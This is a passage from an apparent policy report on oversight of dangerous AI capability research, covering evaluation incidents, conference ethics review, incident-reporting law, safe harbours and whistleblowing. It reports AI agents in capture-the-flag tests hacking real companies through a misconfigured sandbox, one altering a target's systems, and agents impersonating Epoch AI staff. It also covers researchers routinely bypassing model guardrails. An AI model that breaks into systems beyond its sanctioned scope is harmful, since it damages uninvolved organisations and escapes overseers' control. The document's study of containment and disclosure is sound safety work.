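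The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a simulated network to find hidden information. The machines were supposed to be cut off from the internet but weren't. At least one fictional target also had the same name as a real company. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests and that the company corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

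The correction may have been quick once someone noticed the problem, but that took months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents |
| May | Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its old test records and finds its incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and starts notifying the affected organisations |
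| Late July | Irregular tells Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic makes its incidents public |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses an incident in Irregular's tests |
| 5 August | Meta confirms one |
| After mid-September | Google confirms its three |

Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had just revealed that its own agents had broken out of a different test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the error might have lasted much longer.

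Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw in another company's systems during testing. The Information, which broke the story, reported that the model also made changes to those systems. Meta learned of the breach from Irregular. A Meta spokesperson blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full account once the facts were known, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had done nothing sophisticated.

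Google took longest to go public. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but confirmed the incidents publicly only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. That was more than six weeks after Irregular had told Google. Google's model guessed a password in one case and used login details left exposed online in the other two.

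Google justified its silence by saying that the model had stopped each time it realised the target was real and had done no damage, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. The comparison is weak because companies with a bug bounty have invited people to look, and the three hacked companies hadn't. The evaluator's other clients and other evaluators also had an interest in knowing how the tests had gone wrong, whether or not anyone was hurt.

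### What changed afterwards

Anthropic temporarily stopped all external hacking tests of unreleased models. It admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the test environment's set-up. It added monitoring that can intervene during a test, checks that the environment is sealed, and explicit limits in the instructions models receive. Google said Irregular had changed its testing processes too.

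Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, which the company says it fixed before the first disclosure. It promised to publish guidance on running such tests safely. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that the company still hadn't said how many incidents there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that Irregular gave no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes and nothing an outsider could check. Irregular's plans to recheck its test environments continually and have people review more of what models do are sensible, but its clients have to trust that it is carrying them out.

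A government evaluator was more open about a similar failure. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its agents had taken action against real people during a hacking test. It gave the number of incidents and the times it detected them, and paused its riskiest tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and could resume most of the tests it had paused. Being open was probably easier for AISI because a public body doesn't have to worry about losing clients when it admits a mistake.

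The problem extended beyond Irregular. In October, agents in an evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. They obtained no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026).

Better testing contracts would help. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that most contracts define the test but take the evaluator's infrastructure for granted. If an evaluator discovers in October that a machine was wrongly configured in July, the evaluator's clients should be able to find out whether their tests ran on it. To make this possible, the evaluator must record the configuration used for every run. These records would be cheap to keep and useful to university labs too.

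### Could small labs share a board?

Small labs could jointly fund a review board with expertise that none of them could afford alone. Fifteen Bavarian universities already share an ethics committee. A shared board for AI labs could employ specialists in computer security and biosecurity, which most university committees lack. It would also review enough cases to learn from them.

Suppose 20 labs each submit three projects a year, and five reviewers spend a day on each project at $1,000 a day. With another $200,000 for staff, legal advice and insurance, the annual cost would be:

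(20 × 3 × 5 × $1,000) + $200,000 = $500,000

The shared board would cost $25,000 per lab, or about $8,300 per project. A non-profit with a budget of $1 million could pay this, but it would hurt a three-person group on a small grant. If the staff could clear two-thirds of the projects without a full review, the total would fall to $300,000, or $15,000 per lab. These figures are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a donor who supports many small labs could probably pay for the whole board without much difficulty.

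The board's independence depends partly on its funding. A flat annual fee or a grant from several donors would give it less reason to please the labs it reviews than a charge for each review. Member labs could also agree not to take a rejected project to another board without disclosing the first decision. The reviewers would have to come from outside these labs, or they would be judging their friends and competitors.

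Confidentiality would be harder to arrange. An evaluation firm's contract may forbid it from showing outsiders an unreleased model or even revealing that it is testing one. Developers would have to agree in advance that the board could see the test plan. They have some reason to agree after 2026, since Irregular's mistake embarrassed all four of its big clients.

Timing is another obstacle. Evaluators may get only a few weeks with a model before its release, so a board that took a month to review each experiment would make many tests pointless. The board could instead approve a test environment once and let the lab use it for similar experiments until the configuration changed.

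The committee would also need to inspect the test environment, not just read about it. Irregular's tests were meant to run without an internet connection, and a committee that looked only at the plan could reasonably have approved them. A technician who tried to open a web page from one of the test machines would quickly have found that it was online.

The remaining weakness is that labs would join voluntarily. Careful labs would join first, and a founder in a hurry could stay out. Donors could require membership of their grantees, and developers could require it of the firms that test their models. Neither requirement would affect a group that funds itself and works with open-weight models, which it can use without a developer's permission.

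## Ethics review at the point of publication

A lab that pays for its own research and works with open-weight models can avoid most of the reviews described so far, but it often still wants to publish. A paper at a major conference helps researchers find jobs and helps small companies attract staff and investors. Conferences can therefore question researchers who have never faced an ethics board, although the experiment is usually over by then.

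### How machine-learning conferences handle a flagged paper

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, must complete a checklist. It includes questions on whether they followed the conference's code of ethics and what safeguards they set up before releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. They may answer "no" if they give a reason.

Several reviewers then judge the paper, mainly on its technical merit. Any of them can attach an ethics flag, which sends the paper to a second group of reviewers who look only at ethics. NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteer ethics reviewers to read up to five papers each, mostly during two weeks in July. The ethics reviewers describe the risks and suggest changes, but only the programme committee, the academics who select the papers, decides whether to accept the paper. The committee may reject a paper for grossly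 violating the code. This is rare, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others on conditions, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026).

NeurIPS doesn't label flagged papers publicly, and researchers decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This protects them from mistaken accusations, but outsiders can't find out how many papers on hacking agents or toxin models went to ethics review, or what changed as a result.

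Some conferences check a flag before starting a full review. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, which cover research on language technology, require reviewers to justify each flag, and ethics chairs assess the flag first. The guidelines warn that too many flags burden the process and could delay valuable research. At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, the programme chairs study each flagged paper themselves and can bring in extra reviewers.

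All these procedures depend on a reviewer noticing the problem while reading mainly for something else.

### Security conferences question every author

Security conferences tightened their rules partly because of the University of Minnesota's faulty Linux patches. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted the paper on that experiment before the researchers withdrew it. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. Nine of the interviewees brought up the Minnesota paper when explaining why the field had become more sensitive to ethics.

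In 2022 the IEEE symposium and USENIX Security, another of the four, set up research ethics committees. One or two members review each flagged paper, question the authors through the submission system and advise the programme chairs, who decide. In 2025 USENIX Security also made an ethics section compulsory. Hantke and colleagues report that this surprised many authors and that the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing.

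For 2026, USENIX required an appendix of up to one page. By default it had to contain a stakeholder analysis, which means working out whom the research could affect. The authors had to:

- identify everyone affected, including society at large and the research team itself;
- explain how the experiment affected each group and how publication could affect it, now and later;
- describe what they did to reduce the harms, and list the harms that remained;
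- explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it.

A team could satisfy this rule without reducing a particular harm, as long as it admitted the harm and justified going ahead. But the chairs could reject a paper without review if its appendix was missing or inadequate.

IRB approval alone does not satisfy the 2026 guidelines, because review boards are not expected to know computer security well. Authors who study people but have no access to an IRB must say so. Authors also cannot justify their work by citing similar published work, since the balance of harm and benefit may have changed. This last rule is a useful answer to hacking-agent teams that justify each release by pointing to the previous one.

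The appendix was compulsory for only two years. In July 2026, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) made it optional for 2027, though still "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still assess ethics and can ask for more information, and the conference can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need little analysis, so that everyone can concentrate on new or substantial risks.

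That should save much pointless paperwork, but authors who haven't noticed a risk are the most likely to skip the appendix. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that security researchers may neglect ethics because they are unaware of what their work could do. A team testing a hacking agent on its own machines could easily regard this as an established kind of research.

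USENIX Security kept its open-science appendix compulsory. Authors must provide their code, data and other materials or explain why they can't. The possibility that attackers would use them is an acceptable reason. In 2027, a team will therefore have to explain a decision to withhold a hacking agent but not a decision to release one.

For 2027, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires every author to fill in an ethics field, though the answer can be "None". It also expects papers on new attack tools to discuss in detail whether and how someone could use the tools for harm. ACM CCS, another of the four leading security conferences, referred its 2026 authors to that year's USENIX policy.

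| | NeurIPS 2026 | USENIX Security 2026 | USENIX Security 2027 | IEEE symposium 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What authors provide | A checklist | A page with a stakeholder analysis | An ethics appendix, if they choose | An answer on the submission form |
| Who assesses ethics | Reviewers, then ethics reviewers if there is a flag | All reviewers, with an ethics committee for flagged papers | All reviewers | Reviewers, then an ethics committee if there is a flag |
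| Can the conference reject on ethical grounds? | Yes, in rare cases | Yes, even before review | Yes | Yes |

### What authors changed after a flag

To see whether ethics flags change research, Nishi and colleagues followed flagged papers from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to their next version. They chose ICLR because it publishes every submission with its reviews, while NeurIPS and a third large conference, ICML, publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

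The team collected 47,893 submissions to ICLR from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag, about 5%. The yearly number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew rapidly. The flagged papers included 1,857 that were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched a publication database for later versions of these, read the 601 best matches and confirmed 446 resubmissions. For each, they compared the part the reviewer had objected to with the same part of the new version.

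Of the 446 resubmissions, 217 showed no change related to the concern. Another 153 had mainly rhetorical changes to the claims, limitations or discussion of harms. Only 76 (17%) had changes to methods or procedures, such as removing details that identified people, adding a safety evaluation, obtaining consent or restricting access to data.

To find out why, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it. After a rejection, some of those concessions were missing from the next version of the paper. By then the original reviewers had no influence, and the next conference's reviewers might never hear of the objection. This pattern is plausible, but Nishi and colleagues don't count how often it occurred.

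The ethical criticism also carried little weight in the original decision. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers raised it, and in at least one, that reviewer gave the paper a better score than the others did. Authors who wanted their paper accepted next time had more reason to address the technical complaints. One of the three researchers who agreed to an interview had mostly added tables and metrics. Another, who compared review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods essentially unchanged.

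The other 83% are not all failures, because some flags are mistaken and some authors were already doing what the reviewer wanted. The latter was true of six of the 25 papers that the team read closely, but the team chose those papers to cover different situations, so this doesn't give a rate for the whole set. Conversely, some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag.

Abandoned projects are a larger gap. The team found no public resubmission for 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. Authors may have dropped many of these for technical reasons, or published them in a form that the search missed. But if they dropped just one in 18 because of the ethics flag, abandonment would account for about as many changed projects as revision did. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led them to underestimate the effect of flags. They also studied only one conference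 and interviewed only three of the 25 authors they invited.

The flags covered six categories of concern, including privacy and discrimination, and the results don't separate out dangerous capabilities. Flags on papers about hacking agents might lead to even less change. A team can remove names from a data set and still have a paper, but it can't remove a hacking agent's ability to break into computers without losing the paper's main result.

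### What papers on hacking agents report

For *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito of TU Wien in Austria collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was an autonomous hacking agent. They scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the security conferences' 2026 rules and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. Happe did the first scoring, Cito discussed the difficult cases, and both reviewed every score on which two AI models disagreed. They wrote five of the 54 papers themselves.

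| What the authors reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the test environment | 49 | 91% |
| The possibility of misuse (dual use) | 31 | 57% |
| A separate ethics section | 20 | 37% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit IRB review | 0 | 0% |

A countermeasure counted as concrete if the authors had told the responsible company about a security flaw or guardrail bypass, restricted access to their agent for security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, raises the share to about a third. The researchers took much more care to stop their agents from damaging their own labs than to stop strangers from using the agents on other people's networks.

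Nine papers, including an early one by Happe and Cito, described a deliberate guardrail bypass, and none reported telling the model's provider about it. For three other papers, researchers had contacted a provider about dangerous abilities they had seen. Happe and Cito suspect that bypassing guardrails has become so routine in building agents that researchers no longer consider it worth reporting.

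At least half the papers included material that attackers could use. Of these, 21 came with public code and another six printed the instructions given to the agent. Only two papers mentioned that better models would make the agent easier to abuse.

The result for IRBs looks worse than it is, because IRB review did not seem to apply to 44 of the 54 studies, in which the agents attacked only the researchers' own machines. One team mentioned an ethical screening that found no need for an IRB. Review might have been appropriate for the remaining nine, but four of these were borderline cases in which the agent reached a purpose-built test system over the public internet. The ARTEMIS paper, which did report IRB approval, is not in the sample.

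Happe and Cito rightly treat a missing statement as a gap in reporting, not as evidence that the researchers did nothing. A team might have emailed OpenAI about a bypass and not considered it worth mentioning in the paper. In 23 cases, the authors didn't mention releasing their code, and some may have kept it private because of the risk. If all 23 did so, and general advice also counted as a countermeasure, 38 papers (70%) would have at least one. The true share could be anywhere from 15% to 70%.

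A statement in a paper doesn't prove that a safeguard worked, either. An author can write in good faith that the agent had no internet access and be wrong, as Irregular was about its test machines.

### The case against waiting until publication

By the time a paper is submitted, the researchers have usually built the system and run most of the experiments. A conference reviewer can't prevent an accident that has already happened or obtain consent from people who took part months ago. The researchers also want to benefit from their work, so they are much less willing to drop it than they would have been at the proposal stage.

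The reviewer could still influence what the team releases, if the team hasn't already released it. But many AI researchers publish a preprint, a version of the paper posted online without peer review. USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium both allow this while a paper is under review. In the second round for USENIX Security 2026, authors submitted by 5 February and received decisions on 14 May, so a dangerous method could have circulated for 14 weeks before the conference made its decisions. ICLR publishes rejected submissions too, so rejection there doesn't keep a paper private.

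Happe and Cito also compared 35 peer-reviewed papers on hacking agents with 19 preprints. The preprints were about one and a half times as likely to discuss ethics, harms and dual use, and 68% of them came with code or prompts, compared with 40% of the peer-reviewed papers. The samples were too small for any difference to be statistically significant, but there is no sign that peer review had made authors more careful.

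This was hardly a test of the new rules, however. Six security conferences had ethics requirements for 2026, but only two of the 35 peer-reviewed papers on Happe and Cito's list had appeared at any of them, both before 2026. The rest came out in journals or at other conferences, many of them small. This is also a problem because strict rules at the leading conferences won't affect a team that can publish its agent elsewhere.

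### The case for it

Conferences can question authors from small companies, independent groups and countries with few ethics boards. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees gave the lack of boards in many countries as one reason ethics procedures have grown at security conferences. Conferences can also ask about experiments that involve only machines, which an American IRB almost never reviews. Their reviewers usually know the subject. Someone who has built a hacking agent, for example, is better placed than a hospital ethicist to judge whether a new one can do much more than the free tools already available.

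Late review has one advantage over early review. A conference reviewer can read what a self-modifying agent did and take into account whether it was unexpectedly good at hacking.

The rules may also affect research before anyone submits a paper, because authors who know that reviewers will ask about misuse have a reason to think about it while planning the experiment. Words related to ethics were largely absent from papers at the four leading security conferences in the late 2000s but appeared in 22% of them in 2024, before any of the conferences made an ethics section compulsory. More authors now write about ethics, but these figures don't measure whether their experiments became safer.

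Ethics review at publication does not affect a lab that has no interest in publishing academically. For example, an evaluation firm sells its results to clients, and a start-up may prefer to keep its best agent secret.

### Could conferences do better?

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that an ethics flag should follow a paper to the next conference. When resubmitting, authors would confidentially tell the new conference what kind of concern the earlier reviewers had raised, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess it. The ordinary reviewers and the chairs would not see the old review, so a mistaken flag would be less likely to prejudice them.

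The workload looks manageable. Nishi and colleagues traced 446 resubmissions from 2,498 flagged papers. At the same rate, the 1,100 papers flagged in 2026 would lead to:

1,100 × 446 / 2,498 ≈ 196 resubmissions

NeurIPS limits each ethics reviewer to five papers, so 40 people could handle these. The search must have missed some resubmissions, so more reviewers would be needed, but the number would still be small for conferences of this size.

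Authors could fail to mention the flag. USENIX already lets its chairs share submissions with other conferences to catch authors who send the same paper to two places at once. Chairs could use a similar arrangement to check for undeclared flags, which would give authors a good reason to keep the promises they made to the first reviewers. It would not address a dangerous paper that nobody flagged, or one whose authors gave up on conferences and left the preprint online.

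Early review would address the timing problem directly. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences could require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while the authors can still change their data and experiments. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review also takes place early, but it is tied to a grant that researchers want. A conference has nothing comparable to offer at that stage, when many authors don't know where they will submit or whether the experiment will produce a paper.

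Hantke and colleagues discuss two related ideas from security research: registering a study's plan in advance, as medical researchers do, and federated review boards that would examine projects early. If several conferences recognised the same board, authors would need only one approval to submit to any of them, and small labs could use the board too. But no board could read the plans for all the papers submitted to ICLR alone, so a board would have to review only projects that involve particular acts, such as attacking systems that the team doesn't own.

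Happe and Cito want conferences to ask for mitigations as well as discussion of possible harm. They predict that most of the 2026 rules will improve little beyond the paperwork, because a team can comply by describing who might suffer. Testing an agent in a sealed laboratory with known attacks triggers neither an IRB review nor a duty to report new flaws. Happe and Cito would have authors explain what concrete steps prevent misuse and what remaining harm they accept. The explanation would cover the release of the code and advice for defenders.

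Their own data give some support to this prediction. Among authors who acknowledged dual use, 52% offered at least general defensive advice, compared with 9% of the others. The figures for concrete countermeasures were 23% and 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. A rule requiring authors to discuss misuse may therefore produce much more general advice, such as installing updates, but few more restrictions on who gets the agent. Some researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed also warned that too many rules would lead people to have a language model write their ethics section.

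A requirement about release would be harder to satisfy with stock phrases. Before accepting a paper on a hacking agent or a similar tool, a conference could ask the authors to choose between open release, restricted access and no release, and to justify the choice by comparing their tool with those already freely available. Reviewers could check the answer, and the conference could make acceptance depend on it, as USENIX already does when authors promise to share their artifacts. For this to work, authors would have to keep the code private until the decision, even if they had posted the paper as a preprint.

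## Why researchers report risks and accidents, or do not

Conference reviewers, funders and ethics committees depend heavily on what researchers tell them. If an agent gets out of its test network, or a model turns out to be much better at hacking than expected, the team may be the only people who know. Laws on AI incidents rarely require a university or small lab to report such events, so the decision usually depends on how much the team thinks it would suffer for being honest.

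### Who has to report an incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Very few organisations have this duty. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal think tank LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, on 26 January 2026.

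The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

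Most research accidents are much less harmful than those California requires developers to report. When models broke into real organisations during Irregular's tests, the intrusions caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so California would almost certainly not have required a report, even from a frontier developer.

People who don't represent a frontier developer can report voluntarily through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The California Legislature encouraged frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models, but did not encourage small labs to do the same.

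In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice turns this into deadlines, which run from when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

| Type of incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
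| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger the duty to report. The code covers serious cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt, so the break-ins during Irregular's tests might have qualified. But the duty would have belonged to the models' providers, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code, was drafted on the assumption that there would be only about 5 to 15 such providers.

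The EU AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the duty applies to providers who put such a system on the market or into service under their own name. It therefore doesn't cover a research prototype that stays in the laboratory.

The reporting duties that bind universities and small labs mostly come from other fields. A federally funded biologist in the US must report possible dangerous gain-of-function research within 24 hours. EU data protection law gives an organisation of any size 72 hours to report a breach of personal data it holds, unless harm is unlikely. If a lab's hacking agent copied another company's customer records, the duty to report would fall on that company, which might not know about the breach. The lab might have no duty to report it, even though it would know.

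| Channel | Who must use it | Position of a university or small lab |
|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Frontier developers | Voluntary, as a member of the public |
| EU report on a systemic-risk model | The model's provider | No duty if it only rents or tests the model |
| EU report on a high-risk system | The system's provider | Compulsory only if it puts the system on the market or into service |
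| US life-sciences notification | Researchers with federal life-sciences funding | Compulsory for possible DGOF research |
| Telling a software maker about a flaw | Usually nobody | Voluntary, unless a contract or conference requires it |
| Telling a model provider about a flaw | Usually nobody | Voluntary, unless the terms of access require it |
| Whistleblowing | Nobody | Voluntary, with patchy legal protection |

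### Telling the company responsible

Security researchers have a well-established way of reporting software flaws. They tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair (usually 90 days), and then publish. The researcher gets public credit and sometimes a reward, and users get a safer product.

Flaws in AI models fit this routine less well. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so the researcher may have to contact several companies, and none of them may be able to fix the problem completely. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers disagreed about whether to warn a provider before publishing and whether to release the prompts at all. Some shared their findings only with close contacts, which kept the method away from attackers but also from people who could have checked it or built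 a defence.

It is also not obvious to everyone that a bypass needs reporting. The hacking-agent teams studied by Happe and Cito mentioned no such reports, which may reflect habit or self-protection. A researcher who reports a bypass also tells the company that one of its customers broke its rules.

### The legal fear

In 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited much of what safety researchers do, including bypassing guardrails. A company can close the account of a researcher who breaks such terms, or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of Longpre's co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, without warning after he found that its image generator reproduced other people's work. Suspended researchers could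 lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company could also block their credit card and email address.

A team that builds agents on rented models has more to lose, because closing its account could stop every project it has.

A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised computer access, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. It's doubtful that bypassing a model's guardrails violates either law. The Supreme Court narrowed the first law in 2021, and the Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a five-person lab could run out of money before it won the case.

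Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 of US copyright law to study bias in AI systems. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because it thought the obstacles to this research came from companies' terms and account bans rather than from the law. If so, the companies can remove most of the obstacles themselves.

The best survey evidence was published in 2016 and concerns ordinary software. A working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed several hundred security researchers. About 92% said they generally coordinated with the maker in some way when they disclosed a flaw, but 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company. Most of those who feared legal action therefore still reported flaws. The survey can't show how many people had avoided security research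 altogether.

Longpre and colleagues had the same difficulty. They based their account of the fear on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who were deterred from the start. The account is good evidence that the problem exists, but it gives little indication of its size.

They also describe how the fear changes what people study. Some researchers choose milder tests, such as text attacks instead of offensive images. Many use Meta's open-weight models, because they can run them without an account that a provider could suspend. This is unfortunate for oversight, because a strict provider can push dangerous capability research towards open-weight models, where no outsider sees it.

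### What a safe harbour would protect

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The company also treats their testing as authorised, waives the terms that would forbid it, and makes their good faith known if someone else sues them.

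Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It offers an independent review of applications for access and lets researchers appeal against suspensions. Researchers in turn must test only the systems the company has listed, protect users' data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period.

To guard against criminals who claim to be researchers, the proposal would base protection on what a person did, judged afterwards, and the company would not be the only judge. It also suggests that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys. An institution would be responsible for any misuse of the keys it issued, which gives it a reason to check each project. A university could use the same check to ask about containment and release.

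A company can make promises only on its own behalf, however. OpenAI could agree not to sue a team whose agent broke OpenAI's rules, but it couldn't protect the team from prosecution, or from a lawsuit by a hospital whose network the agent had damaged. Safe harbours therefore help much more with reporting flaws than with reporting accidents.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover far more than traditional security bugs, and a coordination centre to pass each report to every company affected. The centre would be especially useful to a small lab, which could report a safeguard bypass that affects several companies once instead of negotiating with each company's legal department.

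### What providers have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although the limits of this protection remained unclear. At the time, Meta and Anthropic protected only traditional security research and kept the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

The most important change since then is probably in the EU's code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. They also promise not to delay publication for more than 30 business days outside exceptional cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign.

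The promise does not protect evaluators who intentionally use their access for something that poses a significant risk to public safety, and a company might argue that drawing out a model's knowledge of toxins poses such a risk. The company can also delay publication for longer if the findings would materially increase systemic risk. This exception is sensible, but it applies to the results that a researcher might find hardest to publish.

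The European Commission defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend financially on the company, which could exclude a firm like Irregular, whose business is testing models. The promise also appears in a passage about evaluators the company has given access to, so a student with an ordinary account probably can't rely on it.

Some companies now pay for reports that their terms once seemed to forbid. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a single method that reliably defeated a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. OpenAI's participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so they could not publish their findings. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a template safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. It is unclear how many developers offer everything in the 2024 proposal,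 particularly an outside party to judge whether researchers acted in good faith.

### Employees who report their own lab

If the head of a project doesn't report a risk, a colleague still may. SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers when they tell California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

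LawAI points out that contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although frontier companies often use them for safety testing. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer, but the employee can also sue for damages.

People at small labs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in every industry but protects only reports of legal violations. Because frontier AI laws don't cover small labs, a reckless experiment at one may not break any law, and an employee who reports it could legally be fired. New York's general law is broader because it covers contractors and also protects reports of serious dangers to public health or safety.

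A US statute on contractors and grantees also protects employees of organisations with federal grants when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general or certain other officials. A university researcher on a federal grant is therefore probably better protected than someone at a start-up funded by private investment.

In the EU, the chairs of the group that drafted the safety chapter warned that whistleblower protection had gaps and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. The AI Office opened one in November 2025. EU protection mostly covers people who report breaches of EU law, so it may not help someone whose lab is doing exempt research.

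Even good legal protection works poorly in a very small team, because whoever makes a report is easy to identify. If a member of a five-person lab reports a problem anonymously, each of the others has at most four people to suspect.

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a researcher knows that a project is risky and considers only the costs. The researcher should declare the risk if:

delay + (chance of refusal × value of project) < audit rate × chance of detection × penalty

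The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. The project is worth 1 to the researcher. Waiting for a review loses the researcher 0.2, and the chance of refusal is 0.3. An audit covers 25% of undeclared projects and detects half of the hidden risks in the projects it covers. The penalty is 5, roughly what a researcher who completes one such project a year would lose from a five-year funding ban.

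Declaring: 0.2 + (0.3 × 1) = 0.5

Hiding: 0.25 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.625

Declaring has only a slight advantage over not declaring when 25% of cases are audited, which is the most that the U.S. government allows its life-sciences review panel to audit each year. At an audit rate of 20%, the advantage disappears.

| Illustrative change | Cost of declaring | Cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
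| None | 0.5 | 0.625 | Declare |
| Audit rate falls to 10% | 0.5 | 0.25 | Hide |
| No audits | 0.5 | 0 | Hide |
| Audits detect only 20% of hidden risks | 0.5 | 0.25 | Hide |
| Audit rate 10%, but delay falls to 0.05 and refusal to 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Declare |
| No audits, but a 15% chance that a colleague exposes the project | 0.5 | 0.75 | Declare |

When there are no audits and no colleague is likely to talk, researchers have only conscience, reputation or some reward as a reason to report risks and accidents. Most research on dangerous AI capabilities is in this position today, because almost nobody audits it.

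The fifth row is the most useful for a university, which may not be able to afford many audits but can make reviews quicker and less likely to end in refusal. The last row suggests that protecting whistleblowers could partly replace audits at little cost.

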